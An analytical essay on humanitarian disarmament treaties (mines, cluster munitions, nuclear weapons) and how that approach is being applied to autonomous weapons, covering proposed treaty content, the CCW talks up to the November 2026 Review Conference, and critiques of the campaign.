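# Humanitarian disarmament as a model for governing AI harms

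## What humanitarian disarmament is and how it works

Humanitarian disarmament is an approach to arms control that seeks to prevent and remedy the human and environmental harm weapons cause, through norms that governments make with civil society and survivors. Earlier arms control aimed mainly to keep states safe from one another. Campaigners and sympathetic governments developed the humanitarian approach in the 1990s, while trying to ban anti-personnel landmines. It has since produced three prohibitions: the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. The same movement now wants a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. This campaign has brought the approach into the debate over how to govern AI.

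Its best-known theorist, Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School and Human Rights Watch, is also part of the movement. She did field research on cluster munitions in Afghanistan, Iraq, Lebanon and Georgia. According to the author's note to her 2018 article on the nuclear ban, *A 'Light for All Humanity'*, she also took an active part in negotiating both that treaty and the one on cluster munitions. Her writings are probably the fullest account of how the approach works. Because she is an insider, her judgments that it has succeeded seem to warrant more caution than her descriptions of the treaties, which anyone can check against the texts.

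*Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic with Docherty as lead author, identifies three features of the approach: a purpose centered on people, a collaborative and inclusive process, and provisions that both prevent and repair harm. The definition has broadened since Docherty's early work, which treated absolute bans as characteristic. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues, 2023), an overview for a general audience, counts restrictions as well as bans, and political commitments and national laws as well as treaties. The movement now claims the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports, and a 2022 political declaration on bombing and shelling in towns. The broader definition makes it easier to apply the approach to new subjects, but harder to say what would fall outside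 it.

### The law of war and the three types of treaty

Every weapon already falls under international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Its central rule, distinction, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and forbids them to attack civilians. States codified that rule in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An older rule, which dates to an 1868 declaration against small explosive projectiles, forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. In cases that no treaty covers, the Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

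Much of international humanitarian law governs conduct in individual attacks. It works poorly for landmines because the victim sets off the weapon, sometimes years after the soldiers have left, and a child can trigger a mine as easily as a soldier can. A treaty that bans the weapon altogether avoids the need to judge each use.

States have made such treaties for different reasons. *Ending Civilian Suffering* (Docherty, 2013) sorts modern weapons treaties into security, hybrid and humanitarian types according to the interests that shaped them, and compares one example of each.

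Docherty uses the term "security disarmament" for treaties made mainly to protect states from one another, and her test case is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Its preamble ties the ban to the UN Charter and to general disarmament. The phrase "for the sake of all mankind" appears in the sixth of ten paragraphs, and the preamble does not mention individual victims. The negotiating history also suggests that security was the main concern. By the 1970s the major powers had alternatives to chemical weapons that depended less on the weather, and they worried about chemical weapons spreading to other countries. The treaty bans the weapons outright and backs the ban with intrusive checks, including short-notice inspections that one party can demand on another's territory. It contains almost nothing for people already injured by chemical weapons.

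The hybrid type balances military against humanitarian considerations. Docherty's classic case is the CCW, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty to which states attach separate protocols on particular weapons. CCW members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so one determined government can stop a proposal that all the others support. That rule settled the outcome when members revised the landmine protocol in 1996. Forty states had endorsed a complete ban by the end of the conference, but major military powers said they needed mines and blocked it. The resulting text, Amended Protocol II, is a set of technical conditions:

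- It forbids anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find.
- Mines scattered from a distance must be able to destroy and deactivate themselves.
- Mines laid by other means may lack those devices if troops mark and monitor the area and clear it before they leave.
- Stockpiling remains unregulated.

The Mine Ban Treaty followed a year later and is the first treaty that Docherty classes as humanitarian. Its preamble opens with the "hundreds of people every week" whom mines kill or maim, and it never mentions the UN Charter.

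Docherty concedes that the types overlap. The Mine Ban Treaty took its absolute ban almost word for word from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it had a precedent for mine clearance in Amended Protocol II. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 counts as a security treaty, yet it lacks the rigorous verification that Docherty associates with that type. The Mine Ban Treaty was new in 1997 because it combined a ban as strict as those on weapons of mass destruction, applied to a conventional weapon that armies still wanted, with duties toward the people mines had already hurt.

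### What the treaties require

Under Article 1 of the Mine Ban Treaty, parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The phrase covers wars between states, civil wars and peacetime. Article 19 rules out reservations, so a state cannot join while exempting itself from particular provisions. Article 20 allows a state to withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Five European states left in 2025 and 2026.

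What an "absolute" ban covers depends heavily on its definitions. The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines set off by a person but not those set off by a vehicle, even when the vehicle mines carry devices that explode if someone tampers with them. The text that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) agreed in Dublin excludes munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The stated reason is that such designs avoid indiscriminate effects over a wide area and the danger of unexploded remnants. Negotiators had to decide which designs caused the harm they objected to, and then describe those designs in terms an engineer could apply.

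Alongside the bans stand remedial obligations, which are duties to repair past harm. These have changed most from one treaty to the next.

| | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Nuclear ban (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated land | Clear within 10 years, extendable (Art. 5) | Clear within 10 years, extendable (Art. 4) | "Necessary and appropriate" steps toward remediation (Art. 6) |
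| Help for victims | Duty on every party "in a position to do so" (Art. 6) | Duty on the affected state, with help from others (Arts. 5, 6) | Duty on the affected state, with help from others (Arts. 6, 7) |
| States that used the weapon in the past | No separate duty | "Strongly encouraged" to help with clearance (Art. 4) | "Responsibility" to assist affected parties; covers testing too (Art. 7) |
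| Destruction of stockpiles | Within 4 years (Art. 4) | Within 8 years, extendable (Art. 3) | Required (Art. 4) |

The cluster munition treaty was the first disarmament treaty to define "victim". The definition covers people with physical or psychological injuries, economic loss or social marginalization, as well as their families and communities. Article 5 requires the affected state to assess victims' needs, adopt a plan and budget, and consult victims and their organizations.

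The nuclear ban kept this structure. Its Article 1 (official text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross) repeats the "never under any circumstances" formula and adds a ban on threatening to use the weapon, which matters because deterrence depends on threats. The duty to assist victims closely follows the wording of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. *Humanitarian Disarmament, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and Japan* (Docherty, 2019) describes how the treaty turned the duty to clear explosive remnants into a duty to clean up radioactive contamination, and gave states that had used or tested the weapon an explicit obligation to help.

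That second extension is weaker than it looks, because the clause binds only states that join the treaty, and the nuclear powers boycotted the negotiations (the clause is reproduced in Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Implementing Victim Assistance and Environmental Remediation under the Treaty on the Prohibition*, 2022). In *You were bombed and now you have to pay for it*, the legal scholar Anna Hood objects that the treaty places the main burden of repair on the countries that suffered the explosions. Docherty replies that the duties exist to meet people's needs and do not assign legal blame, that other parties must share the cost, and that affected states can still seek redress elsewhere. This explains the design fairly well, since a state can organize care on its own territory without the responsible government's cooperation. But it does not answer Hood's complaint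 about fairness, at least while the responsible governments stay outside the treaty.

Implementation is the other distinctive element. A party that suspects another of breaking the Mine Ban Treaty can send a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other party has 28 days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, a meeting of the parties can take up the matter and decide, by majority vote if necessary, to send up to nine experts to investigate. No state had formally used the procedure at the time of Docherty's article, and the cluster munition treaty left out the expert missions. Docherty takes the lack of use as a sign that cooperation works, but it could also reflect what Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, whom she quotes, describes as parties' reluctance to disturb the good feeling around the treaty.

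Finally, the 2008 treaty is meant to influence governments that refuse to join. Article 21 obliges parties to promote the treaty's norms and discourage other states from using cluster munitions, although it lets their troops take part in joint operations with those states. The mechanism is stigmatization, which means making a weapon so discreditable that even states outside the treaty become reluctant to use it.

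### From casualty records to a treaty

The landmine campaign set the pattern for how such treaties come about, beginning with evidence of harm. Nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and a year later Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published a book-length report on the weapon. Such documentation changes what diplomats have to discuss. The Mine Ban Treaty's preamble lists the harms as casualties, blocked reconstruction and refugees who cannot go home.

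The law of war weighs suffering against military need, so evidence of suffering is not enough by itself to justify banning a weapon. The 1868 declaration against explosive bullets rested on the grounds that they hurt people needlessly and that governments did not consider them a military necessity. Landmines were a harder case than chemical weapons, which the great powers had decided they could do without. Campaigners therefore have to dispute a weapon's military usefulness or show that it cannot justify the harm the weapon causes. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic still advises them to argue partly in military terms, by pointing out that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal and so protects a state's own soldiers and civilians.

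Survivors take part in their own right. According to Docherty and colleagues, they give personal testimony and lobby based on what they know about their own needs, while NGOs provide research and apply pressure, and the ICRC offers legal advice on drafting. Governments do the negotiating. For landmines, the leading governments were middle powers. Canada led the process, Austria wrote the draft text and Norway hosted the final conference.

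The decisive step was to negotiate outside the CCW. Dissatisfied with the 1996 protocol, a group of states met in Ottawa that October and declared their aim of a total ban. The talks that followed became known as the Ottawa Process. In December the UN General Assembly urged all states to pursue such an agreement. A Bulgarian government document on the treaty gives the vote as 155 to none, with 10 abstentions. Experts discussed a text in Vienna in February 1997. In June, according to the treaty history on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, 154 countries attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration calling for negotiations based on the Austrian draft. Because the declaration set the goal before negotiations began, the final conference could concentrate on how to write a ban and spend little time on whether to have one.

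That conference opened in Oslo on September 1. The United States attended as a full participant and tried to amend the draft in the last days, but pro-ban states overwhelmingly rejected the changes, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Under the CCW's rules, the United States could have blocked the text. In Oslo, 89 states adopted it on September 18, and the treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on December 3, 14 months after the first declaration. It would enter into force once any 40 states ratified it, so no single government could delay it by refusing to join. The parties also vote when they cannot agree. A majority decides whether to extend a clearance deadline, and two-thirds can amend the treaty. The drawback of this approach is that governments that lose the argument can decline to join.

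After adoption, the NGOs turned to monitoring. Parties must report every year on their stockpiles, minefields and progress in destroying both. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes the *Landmine Monitor*, which lets outsiders compare government reports with researchers' findings. This partly makes up for the lack of compulsory inspections, but it also means that the organization that campaigned for the treaty is one of its main judges.

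The Oslo Process on cluster munitions followed the same sequence. Efforts inside the CCW failed again, and in February 2007 a group of states meeting in Oslo committed themselves to a treaty by the end of 2008. Preparatory meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 states adopted the convention in Dublin in May 2008. By Docherty's count, the process took 16 months. Major military powers led by the United States then promoted a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned some cluster munitions, permitted others for 12 years and left the rest legal indefinitely. The CCW's consensus rule, which had earlier frustrated the ban's supporters, now helped them protect the stronger treaty. In 2011 a group of 50 states, nearly all of which had joined the new convention, declared that there was no consensus, and the proposal failed.

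The nuclear ban got past deadlock in a different way, by going through the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority. In 2016 the Assembly voted to open negotiations despite opposition from nuclear-armed states. The conference met in New York for about four weeks between March and July 2017, based on the dates in *Treaty overview* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. By September 2025, 74 states had ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*.

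## The case for a humanitarian treaty on autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic made the first extended case for a treaty in their November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which asked governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone built them. A month earlier, Human Rights Watch and other NGOs had formed the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, modeled on the landmine campaign. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic have since published a long series of reports, many of them led by Docherty. The early reports rely heavily on what machines cannot do, while later ones put more weight on objections that would hold even if the machines improved.

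### The objections to machines that choose targets

The 2012 report begins with distinction, the requirement to tell fighters from civilians. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, so telling them apart depends on reading people's intentions. The report gives the example of a mother who runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably recognize the mother's fear and the children's game, while a machine might register one person charging and two others with weapons.

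Human Rights Watch makes a related argument about proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The two have no common unit. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would decide with the information available, and the value of a target can change within hours. Human Rights Watch therefore doubts that programmers could settle such questions in advance.

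Both arguments are vulnerable because they rest partly on forecasts about technology, and AI systems interpret images and situations far better now than they did in 2012. The proportionality argument seems stronger because it concerns a value judgment that the law assigns to people. But a commander could claim to have made that judgment when launching the weapon. How convincing that claim is depends on how long the weapon then operates and how much the commander knows about what it will encounter.

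*Mind the Gap*, the two organizations' 2015 report, examines who could be held responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. It accepts that a commander who deliberately used such a weapon against civilians would be guilty of a crime, but finds responsibility harder to assign when the weapon kills civilians and nobody intended it. The machine cannot form criminal intent, and punishing it would be pointless. Command responsibility, the doctrine that holds superiors liable for crimes they should have prevented, requires a subordinate who commits a crime and a superior who could have foreseen it. Civil suits offer little more, because US law largely shields the military and its contractors, and victims abroad rarely have the money or evidence to prove a design defect. The report calls the result an accountability gap. A compensation fund could pay the victims, but the report argues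 that it would not assign moral blame or deter future attacks.

The argument from dignity depends least on the state of technology. In *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), Human Rights Watch and the clinic wrote that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, so letting it decide to kill treats the victim as an object. *Heed the Call* (2018) ties this argument to the Martens Clause. It argues that the clause's "principles of humanity" require compassion and human judgment in decisions about force, and it cites opposition among governments, scientists and the public as evidence of the "public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful. One objection to the dignity argument is that an artillery shell cannot understand the value of a life either. Advocates answer that a person still chooses what the shell strikes.

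*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the most recent report in the series, extends the case beyond war and predicts that police forces and border agencies will acquire autonomous weapons too. Human rights law is much stricter than the law of war about killing. Officers may use lethal force only when it is necessary to protect life, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. Meeting that test often means talking to a frightened or confused person, which a machine probably could not do, according to the report. It also argues that armed machines could scare people away from protests and that developing and using such systems would require mass surveillance.

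The same report contains the fullest version of the argument about bias. Developers' assumptions and skewed training data can cause a system to misidentify some groups more often than others. When nobody can explain how the system reached a decision, victims will also struggle to prove discrimination. This argument has more evidence than most of the others because researchers have measured such errors in civilian facial recognition. It supports limits on systems that identify people but hardly applies to a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles.

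### What the treaty would prohibit and what it would regulate

The 2012 demand was for a single ban. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch and the clinic set out a more elaborate treaty. It would cover every weapons system that selects and engages targets based on sensor data, including some missile defenses that navies already use. The treaty would take the two-tier approach, which prohibits some of these systems and allows most of them under conditions.

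The proposed treaty would set a general obligation, above both tiers, to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The obligation is meant to cover designs the drafters did not foresee, so it concerns conduct and names no particular technology. The treaty would prohibit systems that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It would also prohibit systems that target people, whatever the level of control, on the grounds that sensor profiles of human beings are dehumanizing and prone to bias. For all other systems, states would accept positive obligations to keep people in control in practice.

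The 2020 report breaks that control down into three parts:

- The operator understands the surroundings and how the system works, and has time to deliberate.
- The system is predictable and reliable, passes relevant information to the operator, and allows the operator to intervene after activation.
- Commanders limit where the system operates and for how long.

Much of this reappears in the draft text that CCW experts discussed in 2026. In Human Rights Watch's September 1 statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Docherty singled out paragraph 36 as one to keep. It calls for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", limits on the type of target and on the scale, duration, area and number of engagements, and a way to switch the weapon off. It would allow only humans to change the targets or the mission. Docherty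 also wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", presumably so that no government could later interpret either as something software provides.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a similar structure but relies more on legal reasoning. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, it calls for prohibiting only those autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating international humanitarian law, including unpredictable systems and systems that target humans directly. Its earlier position paper, from 2021, gives examples of restrictions on the rest, such as allowing their use only against objects that are military by nature, like tanks, and only where no civilians are present.

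| | Stop Killer Robots | ICRC | CCW draft, as of September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that people cannot adequately control or predict | Ban | Ban | Ban if they cannot comply with the laws of war |
| Systems that target people | Ban | Ban | No ban |
| Other autonomous weapons | Allow with meaningful human control | Allow with limits on target, area, duration, situation and scale | Allow with human judgment and control |

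The campaign and the ICRC therefore agree on most of the treaty's contents but differ more on the reasons for it. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots worries that governments now treat the issue as a matter of complying with existing law and are losing sight of the broader importance of human control. If legal compliance is the only test, a sufficiently accurate machine could pass it, and the case for banning anti-personnel systems would weaken as the technology improved. The ICRC's formula is easier for governments to accept because it builds on rules they already recognize, but it is more vulnerable to such improvements in accuracy.

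### What carries over from landmines

The ban on targeting people is the proposed treaty's closest link to the Mine Ban Treaty, which also covers only anti-personnel weapons. A landmine is in a sense a crude autonomous weapon, since a sensor triggers it when no soldier is there to decide. Both campaigns have also relied on an NGO coalition, legal advice from the ICRC, and leadership by smaller and middle powers, including Austria.

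The regulated tier departs from that precedent. Its conditions on area, duration and deactivation resemble those in Amended Protocol II, the 1996 landmine protocol that campaigners rejected as inadequate. But advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons combine such conditions with outright bans, and would probably regard the conditions alone as another failure.

A larger change is that the treaty is meant to precede most of the harm. Landmine campaigners had hospital records and amputees who could testify, while campaigners against autonomous weapons began with hypothetical scenarios and still have few documented victims. Their preferred precedent is therefore the CCW's Protocol IV of 1995, which banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. The ICRC cites it as proof that early action works. It does show that states can ban a weapon in advance, but it came out of the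 consensus forum that campaigners now want to leave, and it required the major powers to agree.

The time for prevention may be running out. Stop Killer Robots reports that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, and the ICRC calls them a reality. According to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones that can strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones, but they have not been widely deployed. The campaign also points to civilian harm linked to American military AI in Iran and Israeli military AI in Gaza. Those examples are weaker support for this treaty, because software that recommends targets falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapons system if a person makes the decision to attack.

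Proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons have largely dropped remedial obligations. Neither the ICRC's paper nor the campaign's 2026 paper calls for victim assistance or clearance. That is understandable for a preventive treaty, but these obligations were one of the features that made the landmine treaty new. If deployment continues while governments talk, campaigners may have to add them back.

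### Thirteen years of talks

CCW members first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. Experts held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 Review Conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts. The next Review Conference, in December 2021, ended without agreement to negotiate a treaty.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic concluded that the forum was the problem. In *An Agenda for Action* (November 2022), they proposed two alternatives. States could set up an independent process, as they had in Ottawa and Oslo, or negotiate through the UN General Assembly, as they had for the nuclear weapons ban. Either would set a deadline, let a majority decide, and give survivors and NGOs a proper role.

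Most governments chose to give the CCW talks in Geneva more time. In November 2023, CCW members extended the expert group's work and asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, *Final report*, 2025). Frustration soon returned, and Varella (2024) complained in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, that almost halfway through the mandate the group could not be further from a meaningful outcome.

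The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group stipulated that there was no consensus on any part of the text until there was consensus on all of it, and it left open whether an eventual instrument would be binding. A bracketed phrase would confine the elements to the scope of the CCW. This limit matters for the human rights argument because the CCW applies to armed conflict, so a protocol to it would probably not cover policing.

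Meanwhile, in December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, urging CCW members to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations. Voting for such a resolution is a smaller commitment than supporting a treaty. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of a legally binding instrument, so at least 34 of the governments that voted for the resolution were not on that list.

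In her statement of September 1, Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, although it lacked both a ban on systems that target people and references to human rights law. She told the delegates that those changes "can wait for negotiations". By then, the advocates were willing to accept an incomplete text in the hope that it would get negotiations started.

The experts adopted their report by consensus three days later, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a UN transcript. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, described the final version as heavily watered down. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold,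 2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) notes that 163 countries voted for a further UN resolution on October 29.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

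The conference opened in Geneva on November 16. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). At the midpoint, the Stop Killer Robots campaign announced that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Swiss broadcaster swissinfo put the number at nearly 100, in a passage reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

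Under the consensus rule, those numbers did not decide the result. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructed how the mandate shrank:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed the operative parts, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
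- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty.
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

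On November 21, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will report back in 2028, and the decision does not mention legally binding rules, according to a Politico report cited in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) also described a compromise under which the eventual rules could be binding or optional.

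Russia was the most open opponent. It objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers including the European Union, and refused to accept the word "negotiate". The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, but this evidence is weaker because the diplomats were anonymous. France and Germany took intermediate positions. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which had pressed for a treaty, compromised in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat said.

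The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward in humanitarian disarmament, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new wording makes some progress, because the old mandate covered only "elements of an instrument" and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the critics' view seems more accurate, because any one government can still block the result and supporters of a treaty lost the promises on content and legal force that they had sought.

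### Leaving the CCW

Within hours, campaigners were calling for another forum. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the AI think tank, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". The phrase suggests the UN General Assembly, though Tegmark did not name it. Løvold likewise wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to go elsewhere, and quoted the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who said the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". These appeals came from campaigners and a scholar. A new process would need a government willing to host it and announce a goal, as the landmine campaign had in October 1996.

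The two routes from 2022 remain available. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots described another that would keep a formal link to the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties agree, which now means at least 65, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. The campaign reported that 66 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, although some of them might hesitate to call for a conference over Russian and American objections.

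Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore argue that a majority can open negotiations but cannot conclude them. An independent process or one under the UN General Assembly would avoid that dispute. It could also cover policing and border control, which the human rights case for a treaty requires and a CCW protocol would probably leave out.

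## Objections: AI does not fit, and the military powers stay out

The failure in Geneva has at least two possible explanations. Campaigners may have applied a method that worked on landmines to a technology too different from them. Or the method may be sound but useless against governments that expect the technology to help them win wars. Better drafting could fix the first problem, but it would not persuade Russia or the United States to join.

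### A function, not a class of weapon

Two political scientists argued in 2020 that autonomous weapons fit the model poorly, after comparing the campaign against them with earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They judged each campaign on how it described the issue, which actors it recruited and pressured, and which institution it chose for the negotiations. In their framework, a good description is simple, concrete and emotional, and builds on a rule that governments already accept. They thought the new campaign had done well at building a coalition and educating diplomats, but was weak in its description of the issue and its choice of institution.

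Blinding lasers show how favorable the conditions for a ban can be. Sweden and Switzerland began to pursue a ban in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings on the subject between 1989 and 1991. The ICRC tried to persuade governments with medical and legal evidence rather than shame them in public. The injury was easy to imagine and impossible to treat, so the ICRC could argue that the weapon caused unnecessary suffering to soldiers. The United States initially opposed a ban but later led the support for one.

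The protocol that CCW members adopted in October 1995 was also narrow. France and Germany had wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to blind permanently, and the American position prevailed in a closed meeting. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide munitions, even though these can blind people by accident. Because the major powers gave up only one use of lasers, the protocol is a weaker precedent for constraining them than campaigners suggest.

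| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a ban would cover | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Mines that a person sets off | A function that many weapons could have |
| Characteristic injury | Blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| Legal basis | Unnecessary suffering | Distinction | Human control, not yet an explicit rule |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | No single leader |
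| Forum | CCW | Outside the CCW | CCW |

The most important difference is that autonomy is a function, not a class of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any weapons system to varying degrees, and an operator may be able to switch it on for one task and off for the next. An autonomous drone can look the same as a remotely piloted one. This makes it hard to draw the clear line that stigmatization needs. It would also make compliance harder to check, since inspectors can count mines in a warehouse but would have to examine software to know what a drone can do.

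Lasers are a general technology too, but negotiators could single out the use they objected to by the injury it caused, blindness. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury, because they kill with the same bullets and explosives as other weapons.

The third problem was the campaign's early reliance on the argument that autonomous weapons could not distinguish civilians from combatants, an objection that better machines could answer. The two political scientists recommended arguing mainly from human dignity, demanding a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban, and changing the CCW's voting practice so that a majority could decide.

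### How the criticism has held up

Support has grown far more than readers of the 2020 comparison might have expected. The comparison counted 30 CCW members in favor of a ban, with Austria the only one from the European Union, and suggested that a new norm needs the support of about a third of all states, some of them influential, before it spreads on its own. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, well over a third. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the 30 states wanted a prohibition, while the 98 include governments that may want a treaty that leaves most autonomous weapons legal.

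That change in the demand counts in the critics' favor. The campaign had begun to adopt positive obligations by 2019, and they are now central to the two-tier approach. Because those obligations concern how people use a weapon, the proposed treaty does not need a perfect definition of an autonomous weapon. The objection about fit is therefore much stronger against the slogan "ban killer robots" than against the treaty.

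Events have also weakened the complaint that the issue sounds like science fiction. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that these weapons are causing daily casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Activists cited by ABC News saw much more limited use. The disagreement may come partly from how people define an autonomous weapon. If a pilot picks the target and software completes the approach after jamming cuts the radio link, some observers will call the drone autonomous and others will not.

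Wider use of AI in weapons has not solved the problem of evidence. Surgeons could recognize a mine wound, but they cannot tell from a drone victim's injuries whether a person or a program chose the target. The proof would usually be in the weapon's records, which the army that fired it controls. To repeat the landmine strategy, campaigners would need leaks, captured equipment or cooperation from armies, all of which are less dependable than hospital records.

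Campaigners have taken up the advice to argue from dignity, but the draft that experts discussed in 2026 left out the ban on systems that target people, the provision that follows most directly from dignity. The argument seems to have persuaded the movement more than it has persuaded the governments that decide by consensus.

Campaigners also disagreed over whether to drop arguments about arms races. Concern about autonomous weapons began among scholars, some of whom formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, before Human Rights Watch took up the issue. Besides harm to civilians, critics of the weapons feared that rival machines could escalate a crisis faster than leaders could stop it, and that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers died. These security arguments fit awkwardly into an approach that starts from victims, and a government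 can cite an arms race as a reason to build faster.

However, if campaigners drop arguments about arms race instability, they may lose the only argument that appeals to the military powers' own interests, since an unstable arms race threatens those powers too. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic now advises campaigners to point out that regulating arms lowers the risk of escalation and contributes to stability. The clinic presents this as an addition to the humanitarian message, but it brings back much of what the more purely humanitarian version left out.

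Nobody has yet tested the proposal to reform voting. According to the 2020 comparison, consensus is a tradition in the CCW and not necessarily a requirement of the convention. Stanciuc recounts that delegates at the November 2026 conference got around Russia's veto only by talking informally. To change the rule, supporters of a treaty would first have had to outvote Russia on whether to vote. Even then, Russia could have declined to join the resulting protocol, just as the main military powers stayed out of the landmine treaty.

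### The case against a treaty

Governments that oppose new binding rules argue that the existing laws of war are enough. In 2019, states agreed on guiding principles affirming that these laws apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. On this view, a commander who launches a machine that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers is already acting unlawfully, and a treaty would mainly burden governments that intend to obey the law. But each government judges its own weapons, and the existing laws are too general to settle how long a machine may operate unsupervised or how much its operator must understand. The proposed treaty is meant to answer those questions.

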